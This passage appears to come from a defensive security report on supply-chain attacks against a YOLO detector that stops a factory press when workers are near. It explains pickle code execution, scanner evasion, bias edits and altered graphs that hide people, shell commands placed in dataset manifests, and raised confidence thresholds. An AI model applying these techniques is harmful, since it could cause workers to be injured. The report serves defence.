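Kellas and colleagues date the safetensors format to September 2022 and consider it secure, citing independent audits. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, is more cautious and notes that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. It also points out that the library is written in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. This looks like an advantage, given the memory flaw in PyTorch's loader. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation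 in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

Because the format is so simple, the file doesn't describe the network. The user needs code that builds the right architecture, whereas a whole-model .pt file contains most of that information. This is probably part of the reason YOLO users still use pickle.

The factory team could convert its downloaded .pt file to safetensors, but the conversion program has to load the pickle first. If it uses the ordinary loader, any code hidden in the pickle runs at that point and might compromise the computer, even though the converted file would contain no code.

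### How common are unsafe and malicious files?

Kellas and colleagues measured file formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained at least one pickle model. They cite earlier estimates of 41% to 55%. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a higher estimate, that 80% of openly shared models used pickle in 2023.

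Repositories with pickle models had 2.1 billion downloads a month in March 2025, up from about 500 million two years earlier. This figure can overstate exposure because about 1.7 billion of the downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and a person who downloads from one of those may never open the pickle file. Repositories with only pickle models accounted for a little over 400 million. The number of repositories in the survey also grew sevenfold over the same period, so part of the increase reflects the growth of the site.

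Pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Even when a publisher adds a safetensors version, the old pickle file often stays beside it, so a team has to check which file its software fetches.

The number of malicious files is much harder to establish. *PickleBall* gives no total for Hugging Face, which had 2.7 million models by April 2026. It cites a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year, and Kellas and colleagues collected 82 malicious files that two earlier scanning projects had found on the site. Some malicious files found there gathered details of the victim's computer, some stole credentials, and some opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine. Almost all malicious models discovered on Hugging Face use pickle.

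These 82 files were a test collection, so dividing 82 by 2.7 million does not measure the risk. They do show that attackers have used this method on a public site. No one has documented attackers doing the same with altered vision datasets.

### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and shows warnings on its website. Most scanners use a denylist, a list of functions that a harmless model shouldn't need. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. The malicious models were the 82 collected files and two that the researchers built to evade scanners.

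| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a denylist | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for suspicious system operations | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows a fixed list of functions | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
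| PickleBall | Allows only the functions a given library needs | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

A denylist fails whenever an attacker finds something harmful that its makers didn't think of. Of the nine files ModelScan missed, five used functions that weren't on its list. Three others fetched their harmful part only while running, so a static search couldn't find it. ModelScan stopped reading the last file before reaching its end. ModelTracer missed so many because its makers hadn't counted reading or writing files as a sign of attack.

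A scanner also has to interpret a file exactly as the real loader will. *PickleFuzzer* looks for discrepancies between programs that read pickle files. Any such discrepancy could lead a scanner to approve a file that behaves differently when a user loads it.

The miss rates may well understate how often scanners miss new attacks. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious files, so an attack that no scanner had noticed was unlikely to be in the collection. The zeros for the restricted loaders are more reassuring, because an allow-list doesn't depend on recognising the attack. But the test covered only 84 files, and PyTorch's loader turned out to have the 2026 flaw after passing it.

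The 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader blocked came from four libraries, two for text and audio and two for YOLO. The loader rejected every model from those libraries, including all 63 YOLO models (12 for YOLOv5 and 51 for YOLOv11). It would have rejected a model in 15.4% of a broader sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. The 37.7% figure is therefore too high for models in general, though it was far too low for YOLO models. These tests came before Ultralytics added its own allow-list.

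PickleBall is designed to close this gap by analysing a library's source code to determine which functions a benign model from that library needs. The analysis took less than 30 seconds for each of the 16 libraries tested. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but loaded only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. The others use inconsistent names for the same components, so PickleBall treated legitimate components as unexpected.

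Kellas and colleagues concede that an attacker might still build something harmful from permitted functions, though they know of no case. They also exclude edited weights from their threat model.

### Edited weights

Even if the factory's .pt file passes every scan and loads under the tightest restrictions, the last person to save it could have set its weights to any values.

A small example shows how little an attacker has to change. In a simplified detector, the last layer computes a raw score *z* for the class "person" and turns it into a confidence:

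*confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−z)*

The score *z* includes a constant called the bias, which is one of the stored weights. If somebody lowers the bias by 2, every person's score falls by 2. For the five boxes from the first section, that gives:

| Box | Confidence with the original file | Confidence with the edited file | Above the 0.25 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (person) | 0.92 | 0.61 | yes |
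| B (person) | 0.81 | 0.37 | yes |
| C (person) | 0.60 | 0.17 | no longer |
| D (coat) | 0.20 | 0.03 | no |
| E (person) | 0.15 | 0.02 | no |

The press used to stop for three of the four people, and now it stops for two. But the boxes are in the same order as before, and average precision depends only on that order. It stays at about 0.95. (A real YOLO model has several output layers, and some versions multiply two scores together, so the attacker would have to edit a few more numbers and the order might shift slightly.)

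The team could catch this edit by measuring recall at the threshold the machine actually uses, but even that test would not detect a backdoor.

Defences against hidden code do not protect against an edited bias. Safetensors would store the edited value exactly, and the restricted loader would load it, because it is still a valid number. A hash check helps only if the team knows the hash of the genuine file and the publisher was honest.

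### Changed computation graphs

The exported model sent to the plant is often an ONNX file, which stores the weights together with a computation graph. The graph lists operations, such as multiplication and comparison, and the connections between them. The inference server runs the operations in the graph to turn the picture into bounding boxes.

Crighton and colleagues recommend ONNX as a format that doesn't allow arbitrary code. This is broadly right, because an ordinary ONNX file can use only the operations that the server already has. Kellas and colleagues note that some ONNX operations could be abused in particular settings, but they know of no real attack.

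An attacker can also hide a change in the model's graph. Somebody with write access to the file could leave the weights unchanged and add a few operations near the output that lower the confidence score for every detected person when a certain pattern appears in the image. Because each added operation would be plain arithmetic, a scanner that searches for commands or suspicious functions would not flag them.

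A person can read a graph, so it is easier to review than weights. If the factory team still has the .pt file that it tested, an engineer can export that file again with the same software and compare the two lists of operations. Any extra steps should stand out. The comparison will not reveal a problem that was already in the .pt file.

The formats differ in which of these changes they allow:

| Format | Can loading run hidden code? | Can the file change the graph? | Can the file contain edited weights? |
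|---|---|---|---|
| .pt, ordinary loading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| .pt state dict, restricted loading | Not by design, but two published flaws made it possible or likely | No, the user's own code builds the network | Yes |
| Safetensors | No known way | No, the user's own code builds the network | Yes |
| ONNX | Not by design; no known real attack | Yes | Yes |
| TorchScript | Kellas and colleagues list it as a risk | Yes | Yes |

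### When the exported model differs from the tested one

Exporting a detector can change it even if nobody has tampered with the file. YOLOv7 converts models to TorchScript by tracing, in which PyTorch runs the model once on an example image, records the operations it performs and saves that record as the deployed model.

The record is accurate as long as the model performs the same operations on every picture. Suppose a detector brightens dark pictures before looking for people and leaves other pictures unchanged. If the example picture is bright, the recorded model will have no brightening step, so it will perform worse at night than the model the team tested.

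Crighton and colleagues found choices of this kind in YOLOv7's code (finding 10), along with other constructions that tracing can record wrongly. They confirmed the problem with PyTorch's trace checker, which produced an input for which the traced and untraced models gave different outputs. The problem is easy to miss because YOLOv7 traces a model only after saving and reloading it, and the warnings that tracing would normally give are lost in the process.

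The consultants rated the finding medium in severity and high in difficulty. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a model with a backdoor that becomes active only after tracing, so a team that examines the .pt file would see a harmless detector. The consultants showed that the traced and untraced models can differ, which the attack requires, but they did not build such a backdoor.

They recommended that YOLOv7 combine tracing, which records one run of the model, with scripting, which translates the model's code, including its branches. They also recommended running the trace checker before saving and, in the longer term, replacing both methods with `torch.compile`, a newer PyTorch function. PyTorch has since moved away from TorchScript and lists its deprecation among the changes in version 2.10.

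Tracing is still in use, however. For compatibility, the current Ultralytics code turns off PyTorch's newer ONNX exporter and uses the older one, which also works by tracing. Ultralytics models may not have the flaws that the consultants found in YOLOv7, since a model without such choices traces correctly, but a team exporting to ONNX should check for them.

The factory team can check the exported model by running its test photographs, including some from the night shift, through both that model and the .pt file, and looking for boxes that differ by more than rounding error. It should also take its recall figures from the exported model, since that model is connected to the press. These tests would reveal the missing brightening step, but they would miss a backdoor triggered by one particular picture unless the test photographs happened to include it.

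## How can a configuration file become a means of attack?

The factory team copied its configuration file from another project. An attacker who had altered that file could run a program on the training computer, make the software fetch a different dataset, or change a number that affects how many people the detector reports. The changed number would be harder to notice than a program or a strange web address, because it wouldn't look odd to someone reading the file.

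### Architecture text that runs as Python

Each row of a YOLOv7 architecture file describes one layer of the network. In the row `[-1, 1, Conv, [64, 3, 2]]`, the −1 means the layer takes its input from the previous layer, and the 1 means the new layer appears once. `Conv` stands for convolution, a type of layer that scans the image with small filters. The inner list sets 64 output channels, filters 3 pixels wide and a step of 2 pixels.

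YOLOv7 uses `eval` to turn the word `Conv` into the Python code with that name. `eval` treats text as a Python expression and returns the result. For `Conv` the result is the right layer type, but `eval` accepts any expression, and YOLOv7 checks only that the entry is text (finding 3). In Crighton and colleagues' example, an attacker replaces the numbers in one inner list with a string of Python and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The string runs with the engineer's permissions as soon as YOLOv7 starts building the network. As the previous section described, the same thing happens when the layer list comes from inside a pretrained file.

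A safe YAML reader doesn't prevent this, because the string is harmless text until YOLOv7 evaluates it. Some YAML readers are themselves dangerous because they can rebuild Python objects from a file, much as pickle does. The security company Intruder lists an older YOLOv5 flaw that let a crafted YAML file run code through deserialisation, with a severity score of 7.8.

Trail of Bits rated finding 3 high in both severity and difficulty, and notes that close, frequent inspection of the YAML files would reveal the attack. But a YOLOv7 architecture file has around a hundred similar rows, and few engineers read them all before each training run.

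### A download entry that runs as a command

The dataset manifest has an optional entry named `download`. YOLOv7 uses it when the images are missing:

1. It reads the location of the validation images from the manifest and checks whether they are on the disk.
2. If they are missing, it reads the `download` entry.
3. If the entry starts with "http" and ends with ".zip", it downloads the archive and unpacks it.
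4. Otherwise, it passes the whole entry to the operating system as a command.

Step 4 lets an honest project supply a download script, but it also lets anyone who can edit the manifest run any command on the training computer (finding 5, again high in both severity and difficulty). The attack can work even if the team already has the images, because the manifest also contains the location that YOLOv7 checks in step 1, and the attacker can change it to a folder that doesn't exist. YOLOv7 prints the download entry on the screen just before running it, too late for even an attentive engineer to stop it.

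Crighton and colleagues list 17 places where YOLOv7 runs commands in this way, and think many of them can be abused in the same way. One is a training option that names a cloud storage folder for the finished model. In their scenario, a company offers YOLOv7 as a paid cloud service, and a customer uses such a flaw to take control of the company's servers.

### An address that leads somewhere else

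An attacker can also replace the web address in the `download` entry with one that leads to a dataset they chose. The engineer then trains on that dataset, with the same consequences as the poisoning routes described earlier. Because the manifest also specifies the validation images, the replacement archive can include a matching validation set, and the detector will score well on it.

The address can also lead to a zip bomb, a small archive that expands until it fills the disk (finding 8). Ordinary ZIP compression can shrink a long run of identical bytes about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte download can become 10 gigabytes. Crighton and colleagues rated this finding low in severity because it halts the work without giving the attacker control. They recommend checking the archive's size before unpacking it. The check needs to use the unpacked size, since the download is small.

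*ultralytics is vulnerable to Improper File Handling*, an advisory from the security company Aikido, describes a related flaw in newer software. In Ultralytics versions 8.0.30 to 8.4.41, an archive could write files outside the intended folder, and might overwrite a configuration file or a model elsewhere on the disk. Version 8.4.42 blocks archive entries that would do this and skips symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.

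### A threshold that hides people

Suppose an attacker raises the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 on the factory's inference server. The table uses made-up scores for seven people and two objects that the detector mistakes for people:

| What the camera sees | Confidence for "person" | At 0.25 | At 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker standing in good light | 0.91 | press stops | press stops |
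| Worker walking past | 0.74 | press stops | press stops |
| Worker seen from behind | 0.56 | press stops | press stops |
| Worker bending down beside the press | 0.47 | press stops | press runs |
| Worker half hidden by a pallet | 0.38 | press stops | press runs |
| Worker in dark overalls on the night shift | 0.33 | press stops | press runs |
| Worker crouching behind the press | 0.19 | press runs | press runs |
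| Coat on a hook | 0.31 | press stops | press runs |
| Stack of boxes | 0.28 | press stops | press runs |

With the threshold at 0.25, the press stops for six of the seven people (a recall of 0.86). At 0.50, it stops for only three (a recall of 0.43). The attack makes the system miss the people who are hardest to see, such as somebody bending down beside the press, who may well be in the most danger.

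The staff might even welcome the change, because the press no longer stops for the coat or the boxes. Precision rises from 6/8 (0.75) to 3/3 (1.00). A hash check of the model file wouldn't reveal the attack, because the file hasn't changed.

The threshold may also be set in more than one place. The export command in YOLOv7's GitHub documentation builds a threshold of 0.35 into the ONNX file. If the factory exported its detector with that command, then even without an attack, the file discards every box below 0.35 before the server applies its own threshold. The server's settings would still show 0.25, but the press would not stop for the night-shift worker, whose score is 0.33.

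### Other settings with the same effect

Several other settings can remove people from a detector's output. Socket's *yolov7detect*, a listing for a packaged version of YOLOv7, shows a filter that keeps only chosen classes. The filter is off in the example, but setting it to keep only forklifts would remove every person from the results. Swapping the class names in the manifest, as described earlier, has much the same effect.

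The same package sets the overlap threshold for duplicate removal to 0.45. Suppose a second worker stands 80 pixels to the right of the first, and both have boxes of 160 by 360 pixels. The boxes share 80 × 360 = 28,800 square pixels and together cover 86,400, so their IoU is 0.33. The software keeps both boxes at a threshold of 0.45, but lowering it to 0.30 makes the software delete the box with the lower confidence as a duplicate. If the control program stops the press only for people inside a marked danger area, and the deleted box was the only one inside it, the press keeps running.

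Image size matters most for people far from the camera. The factory's frames are 1,280 pixels wide, and the usual YOLOv7 command shrinks them to 640, so a distant worker 40 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide. If somebody changes the setting to 160, the worker shrinks to 5 pixels, and the detector will probably miss them. The finest grid on which YOLOv7 looks for objects has cells 8 pixels wide. An invalid image size can also crash YOLOv7's detection script when it uses a traced model (finding 12). Crighton and colleagues rated this flaw low in severity, but it is the only one of their twelve findings that they also rated low in difficulty.

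Changes to the training settings take longer to take effect because someone has to train the detector first. The hyperparameters file includes a setting that varies the brightness of the training images. An attacker who sets it to zero may produce a detector that works well by day but worse at night, and testing it only on daytime photographs wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Why a malware scanner finds nothing

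Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* describes when the security company's scanner flags one kind of malicious configuration. The file must name code to run, and that code must look suspicious. The line `conf: 0.50` doesn't name any code, contact a website or open a file. Many legitimate detectors run at 0.50, so the value isn't suspicious in itself. It is wrong only for this press, and a scanner has no record of the value the factory team chose.

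*Model Manipulation*, a threat description from the US research organisation RAND, includes configuration among the things an attacker can alter to cause "silent misbehavior that is difficult to detect". It rates such manipulation moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. These ratings also cover altered weights and stolen models, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone tampers with a configuration setting such as a threshold.

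### Settings outside the configuration files

YOLOv7 also depends on settings and saved files that an engineer may never open. The threat model lists environment variables, the resume checkpoint and the label cache as separate components.

Environment variables don't appear in the project's files. Some turn PyTorch's restricted loading on or off, as the previous section described, and others can redirect data. In a copy of YOLOv5's code on Hugging Face, the variable `YOLOv5_DATASETS_DIR` sets the folder where the software looks for datasets. An intruder who changes it could make the software load different photographs without editing the manifest.

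The resume checkpoint includes the detector's weights. If an engineer resumes a paused run without naming a file, YOLOv7 picks the newest checkpoint in its folder of past runs. An intruder who can write to that folder can add their own checkpoint and wait for an engineer to resume a run this way. The compromised monitoring tool in the YOLOv7 threat scenario would give an intruder this access.

The label cache is a saved copy of all the labels, so the software doesn't have to read thousands of small text files each time. If training uses an altered cache, a reviewer who opens the text files will see correct boxes while the detector learns from wrong ones. Deleting the cache before an important training run makes YOLOv7 rebuild it from the text files. This also removes another risk, because Crighton and colleagues found pickle loading in several places, including the code that loads datasets.

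### The same flaw in newer software

Two years after the YOLOv7 review, researchers found `eval` in Ultralytics' current software. According to Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection affecting ultralytics package* (2025), one affected function interpreted configuration values and another checked the image size, so an attacker could have put code where a number such as 640 belongs. The flaw affected versions 8.0.141 to 8.3.225, according to Aikido's *ultralytics is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025). Version 8.3.226 replaced `eval` with Python's `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts only plain values such as numbers, text and lists.

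Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains, has a similar weakness by design. A configuration can contain a `_target_` entry, which names a Python class or function, and other entries that supply its arguments. Hydra's `instantiate` function imports whatever `_target_` names and calls it with those arguments. Programmers mostly use this to build model components, but `_target_` can name any Python function, including one that runs system commands.

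Unit 42 (2026), the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found three machine-learning libraries that passed settings from downloaded models to `instantiate` without checking them:

| Library | Publisher | Where the settings are | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | A YAML file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | A `config.json` file beside the model | July 2025 |
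| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | `config.json`, or the header of the safetensors file | June 2025 |

FlexTok, which processes images, complicates the previous section's favourable account of safetensors. The format worked as designed, since reading the arrays ran no code. But a safetensors header can also hold free-form notes about the model, and FlexTok passed those notes to Hydra. A team that accepts only safetensors files still has to know what its other software does with the text inside them.

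NeMo had been vulnerable since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used its format in January 2026. In October 2025, Unit 42 found that models on the site used over a hundred Python libraries, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra doesn't by itself make a library vulnerable. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026), an attack requires a program that loads an untrusted configuration and passes it to `instantiate`. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious model that used any of the three flaws.

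In some detection toolkits, configuration files are themselves code. MMDetection, a widely used one, uses Python files, so loading a configuration runs it. A team that downloads such a file should review it as it would any other program.

### Searching for malicious configurations

*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) searched 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for malicious configuration files. Simple rules first flagged 13,091 repositories for risky settings containing file paths, 1,324 for settings containing web addresses and 35,761 for settings that named a different repository.

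Almost all of the flagged repositories seem to be false alarms. The researchers scanned 1,000 of them with a tool based on language models, checked the results by hand, and confirmed a risk in two. Both referred to unknown repositories, which could expose anyone who ran them to harmful files. One of the two belongs to an account called HuggingWorm, which sounds more like a security researcher's demonstration than a covert attack.

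A reference to another repository is often benign, since a fine-tuned model's configuration may still name the original model. This probably explains much of the largest count. Because the sample came only from flagged repositories, it cannot be used to estimate what the rules missed. The rules were also not designed to detect unsuitable thresholds.

### Were the YOLOv7 flaws fixed?

There is no sign that the findings were fixed. When Trail of Bits published them in November 2023, it also filed them as issues in the YOLOv7 repository and offered a redesign to remove finding 3. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, dates the last change to the repository before October 2024 to 19 August 2024. Its later record, *GitHub / WongKinYiu / yolov7*, places the last change about a year before mid-2025 and lists 1,566 open issues. An open issue titled "Is this repository still maintained?"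 appears in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / WongKinYiu/yolov7 issues and pull requests*.

The maintainers may have fixed something between November 2023 and August 2024, or since. But the project had 4,351 forks, which are copies that other people maintain, and a fix to the original doesn't reach them automatically, so the factory team should check the code it runs. Trail of Bits advises anyone who already uses YOLOv7 not to let end users supply datasets, model files or configuration files until somebody has made the recommended changes.

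### Repairs

A fixed schema defines which entries a file may contain and what kind of value each may have. Crighton and colleagues suggest Pydantic, a Python library that enforces such rules. A schema could restrict the `download` entry to web addresses, which would rule out shell commands. The confidence threshold needs a narrower rule than most programmers would write, because a schema that allows any number from 0 to 1 accepts 0.50. A schema written for this press could allow only values from 0.20 to 0.30.

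Unit 42 notes that `ast.literal_eval`, the function Ultralytics adopted, accepts only plain values and doesn't run arbitrary code, but a crafted value can still exhaust the computer's memory or crash the program.

An allow-list restricts which components a file can name. Ultralytics instructs engineers to write a new layer type into the package's own code and import it there before using it in an architecture file, so the file chooses among components that programmers have already added. For YOLOv7, Trail of Bits proposed going further by writing each architecture as Python classes in the project itself, which would remove the need to parse an architecture file.

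Hydra's developers first added a blocklist, but Unit 42 found it easy to evade because Python often offers several names for the same function. Denylists in model scanners have the same weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026) records that Hydra 1.3.4 blocks dangerous targets, though an environment variable can override the block. Hydra's developers warn that the block isn't a complete security boundary.

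NVIDIA's fix for NeMo uses an allow-list and checks each name in two steps. It checks that the name starts with an approved package, then imports the object and checks what it is and which module it came from. The second step matters because an approved package may have imported a dangerous function, which is then available under a name that passes the first check.

Hydra 1.4, which Hydra lists as a release candidate, adds an allow-list and discourages running without one. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* requires the list to come from trusted program code and never from the configuration, because an attacker who could edit the list through the configuration could approve the functions needed for the attack. It also notes that approving a function means trusting everything the function can do with the arguments it receives. If the factory approved a function that launches other programs, an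 attacker could still use the configuration to choose which programs to launch.

Reviewing every change is the main defence against a plausible but harmful number. If the factory keeps its settings under version control, a second engineer sees the threshold go from 0.25 to 0.50 and can ask why. Each repair covers different changes:

| Change | Schema | Allow-list | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python text in an architecture row | Rejects it if only numbers and known names are valid | Rejects it | Catches it if the reviewer reads every row |
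| Shell command as the download entry | Rejects it if only a web address is valid | No effect, unless it covers commands | Catches it |
| Address of a different dataset | Accepts it | Rejects it if the list covers websites | Catches it if the reviewer knows the right address |
| Threshold of 0.50 | Accepts it, unless the limits are narrow | No effect | Catches it |
| Environment variable or label cache | No effect | No effect | No effect, since neither is in the reviewed files |

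For the last row, the inference server can log the settings it is actually using, including the relevant environment variables, each time it starts. At the start of every shift, the team can also test the running server with a few saved photographs of workers who are bending down or half hidden. If somebody has raised the threshold to 0.50, the worker behind the pallet no longer triggers a stop, and the test fails before anyone goes near the press.

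## Which scenarios should be dealt with first?

The factory team doesn't have time to fix every problem on its long list at once. It could rank them by the worst harm each might cause, as Mozilla does. It could rate each confirmed flaw by severity and difficulty, as Trail of Bits does. Or it could rate likelihood and impact, as Zhang and colleagues do in their SecMLOps study of a pedestrian detector. These methods can put the same scenarios in quite different orders.

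### Worst-case impact

In Mozilla's half-hour meeting, the analyst gives each threat scenario one of four impact levels. Mozilla ties the levels to thresholds:

| Level | Reputation | Time a small team spends on the problem | Time a large team, the whole company or the users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not much reaction | Less than 24 hours | Less than 2 hours |
| Medium | Emails, bug reports, social media messages | Less than 2 days | Less than 24 hours |
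| High | Technical news | Less than a week | Less than 2 days |
| Maximum | Mainstream news | Longer | Longer |

The analyst also asks how much money the problem would cost, but Mozilla sets no amounts and advises skipping the question when in doubt. The highest level in any scenario becomes the level for the whole service. If that level is High or Maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model and a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. Each recommendation also gets a level based on how much it would help.

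"Worst case" has limits. Mozilla rules out far-fetched events, such as an asteroid strike or simultaneous fires in four data centres.

Mozilla's *Standard Documentation Levels* recommends fixing a Maximum risk immediately, a High one within 7 days and a Medium one within 90 days, while a Low one can stay open indefinitely. If a risk is labelled Unknown, the team should collect more data and doesn't treat it as a higher risk in the meantime. That default seems too relaxed for a machine that can injure somebody.

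Likelihood is estimated from only a few quick questions, such as whether anything similar has already happened. This approach suits a company with hundreds of services, which mainly needs to know which ones deserve a closer look. It is less useful for choosing among scenarios for one service, because several of them tend to get the same level.

### Severity and difficulty

Crighton and colleagues rated the flaws that they had confirmed in YOLOv7's code. Their scales, slightly shortened, are:

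| Rating | Severity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The risk is small, or the client hasn't said that it matters | The flaw is well known, and attack tools exist or somebody could script them |
| Medium | User information is at risk, with possible reputational, legal or moderate financial harm | The attacker has to write an exploit or know the system in depth |
| High | The flaw could affect many users, with serious reputational, legal or financial consequences | The attacker needs privileged access, may need complex technical knowledge, or has to find other weaknesses first |

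Severity can also be Informational, for a matter of good practice that poses no immediate risk. The twelve findings came out as follows:

| Severity | Findings | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 to 5, which let an attacker run commands or code | High for all five |
| Medium | 9 (crafted images crash the inference software) and 10 (the exported model can differ from the original) | High for both |
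| Low | 6 (unencrypted download), 7 (weak check of YouTube addresses) and 8 (zip bomb) | High for all three |
| Low | 12 (an invalid image size crashes the detection script) | Low |
| Informational | 11 (no test suite) | High |

The difficulty rating describes what an attacker needs before the attack can start, so it would be a mistake to read "high severity, high difficulty" as "terrible but unlikely" and put off the repair. For finding 2, the unsafe loading of model files, the hard part is getting a malicious file to the victim. After that, the engineer's own software carries out the attack when it loads the file.

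How hard the attack is depends largely on where a team gets its files. If it loads only files that it made itself, an attacker has to break into its network first. The factory team downloaded a model from a stranger and copied a configuration file from another project, so an attacker could have tampered with either file without breaking in. Crighton and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is very difficult but still call the risk of remote code execution unacceptable for security-critical systems.

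The difficulty scale is not much use for sorting these findings, since eleven of the twelve have the same rating. The exception is a crash in a script, which few owners would fix before a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the computer.

The ratings also seem to conflict with the report's summary, which says that an attacker could crash the system "with low effort" and cites findings 8, 9 and 12. Two of those three have a difficulty of High. The summary probably describes an attacker who already controls the inputs, while the ratings include the work of gaining that control.

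### STRIDE on a pedestrian detector

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. At the factory they could look like this:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone or something else. A laptop poses as the camera.
- **Tampering** is changing data or software without permission. An insider moves a box in a label file.
- **Repudiation** is being able to deny an action because no reliable record of it exists. Somebody changes the confidence threshold on a server that keeps no log.
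- **Information disclosure** is revealing data to people with no right to it. Video of the workers leaks.
- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable. A malformed image crashes the inference server.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining more rights than the owner granted. A command in a manifest runs with the engineer's permissions.

Zhang and colleagues applied the checklist to every element in the data flow diagram of their pedestrian detector: two outside sources, four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. In their method, a security engineer judges the likelihood of each threat from known attack patterns, an architect judges its impact on the system, and an operations engineer estimates its effect on daily operations.

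The result is a matrix with 96 cells. Each contains a letter for likelihood and has a background colour for impact. These are the likelihoods for the elements that matter most to the factory:

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of raw images | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
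| Source of pretrained models | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Flow of raw images into the system | High | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Training | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deployed detector | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Each of the three data stores | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

The whole matrix has 6 cells marked High, 42 marked Medium and 48 marked Low. All six Highs are in the rows for the image source, the image flow and the deployed detector. Tampering is rated Medium for 14 of the 16 elements, so that column is of little use for ranking them.

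Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the image source scores higher than the model source. Part of the reason may be that, in their discussion of spoofing, "raw images" covers both poisoned training data and deceptive pictures shown to the finished detector. Far more people can put something in front of a camera than can alter a training set.

A High rating that is right for live pictures may therefore be wrong for training photographs, so the factory should give them separate rows. The limited evidence on downloads points the other way, since people have found malicious model files on a public site but no deliberately altered vision dataset.

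The text and the matrix don't always agree:

- According to the text, the deployed detector faces a high risk from images crafted to evade it. In the matrix, its only High is for denial of service, with Medium for tampering and Low for spoofing. "Risk" in the text may combine a medium likelihood with a severe impact, or the threat may belong to the image source.
- The text describes all four processes as vulnerable to repudiation. The matrix has two of them at Low and two at Medium. It also has all three data stores at Medium, which the text doesn't mention.
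- The text gives "N" as the letter for a low likelihood. The caption gives "L" for low and "N" for not applicable, and the cells follow the caption.

None of this makes the matrix useless, but the letters are better as prompts for a team's own discussion than as measurements to copy.

The impact scale is clearer. Low impact means a minor disruption, medium means harm to performance or data integrity without direct physical harm or large losses, and high includes human injury. Zhang and colleagues recommend considering likelihood and impact together but give no rule for combining them.

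### Five scenarios at the factory

Suppose the team wants to rank these five scenarios:

- **Bought-up image domain.** The team has added a dataset of image links to its training data. An attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures it hosts, which are less than 1% of the total.
- **Swapped pretrained file.** An intruder at the model's host substitutes a .pt file with hidden code and a backdoor that makes the detector miss anyone wearing a certain sticker.
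- **Edited manifest.** The dataset manifest that the team copied contains a command in its `download` entry, which runs on the training computer.
- **Raised detection threshold.** Somebody changes the threshold on the inference server from 0.25 to 0.50. The settings page has one shared password, which every maintenance contractor knows.
- **Malformed image.** A laptop on the plant network sends a picture that crashes the inference server. The control program stops the press when no boxes arrive.

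All the ratings that follow are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

The backdoor, the raised threshold and the command in the manifest are all Maximum under Mozilla's method. Either of the first two could lead to a serious injury, which would presumably reach the mainstream news, and the command could let an intruder replace the exported model, with the same result. The bought-up domain affects so few pictures that the reasonable worst case is a slightly weaker detector and four days of work for a small team, which makes it High. The malformed image stops the whole plant for perhaps three hours, so it is Medium.

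The team can use the severity and difficulty ratings from the YOLOv7 review. The swapped file matches findings 2 and 4, and the manifest matches finding 5. All three findings are rated high severity and high difficulty. The malformed image matches finding 9, in which the software divides by an image's width or height without checking for zero. That finding is rated medium severity and high difficulty.

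No finding covers the bought-up domain. The closest is finding 6, on training images that arrive over an unencrypted connection, which is rated Low for severity and High for difficulty. The raised threshold isn't a flaw in YOLOv7's code, so a code review would not list it. But if the team audited its own server and confirmed the shared password, it would be fair to rate that scenario High for severity and Low for difficulty.

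To apply the SecMLOps method, the team can take the likelihood from the matrix and judge the impact for its own press. The domain counts as tampering with the image source, and the swapped file as tampering with the model source. The manifest counts as elevation of privilege during training. The threshold counts as tampering with the deployed detector, and the malformed image as denial of service against the detector.

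| Scenario | Mozilla: impact | Trail of Bits: severity / difficulty | SecMLOps: likelihood / impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-up image domain | High | Low / High | High / Medium |
| Swapped pretrained file | Maximum | High / High | Medium / High |
| Edited manifest | Maximum | High / High | Medium / High |
| Raised detection threshold | Maximum | High / Low | Medium / High |
| Malformed image | Medium | Medium / High | High / Medium |

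The table below sorts the Trail of Bits ratings by severity, with the easier attack first when severity is tied. It sorts the SecMLOps ratings in two ways because the study leaves the choice open.

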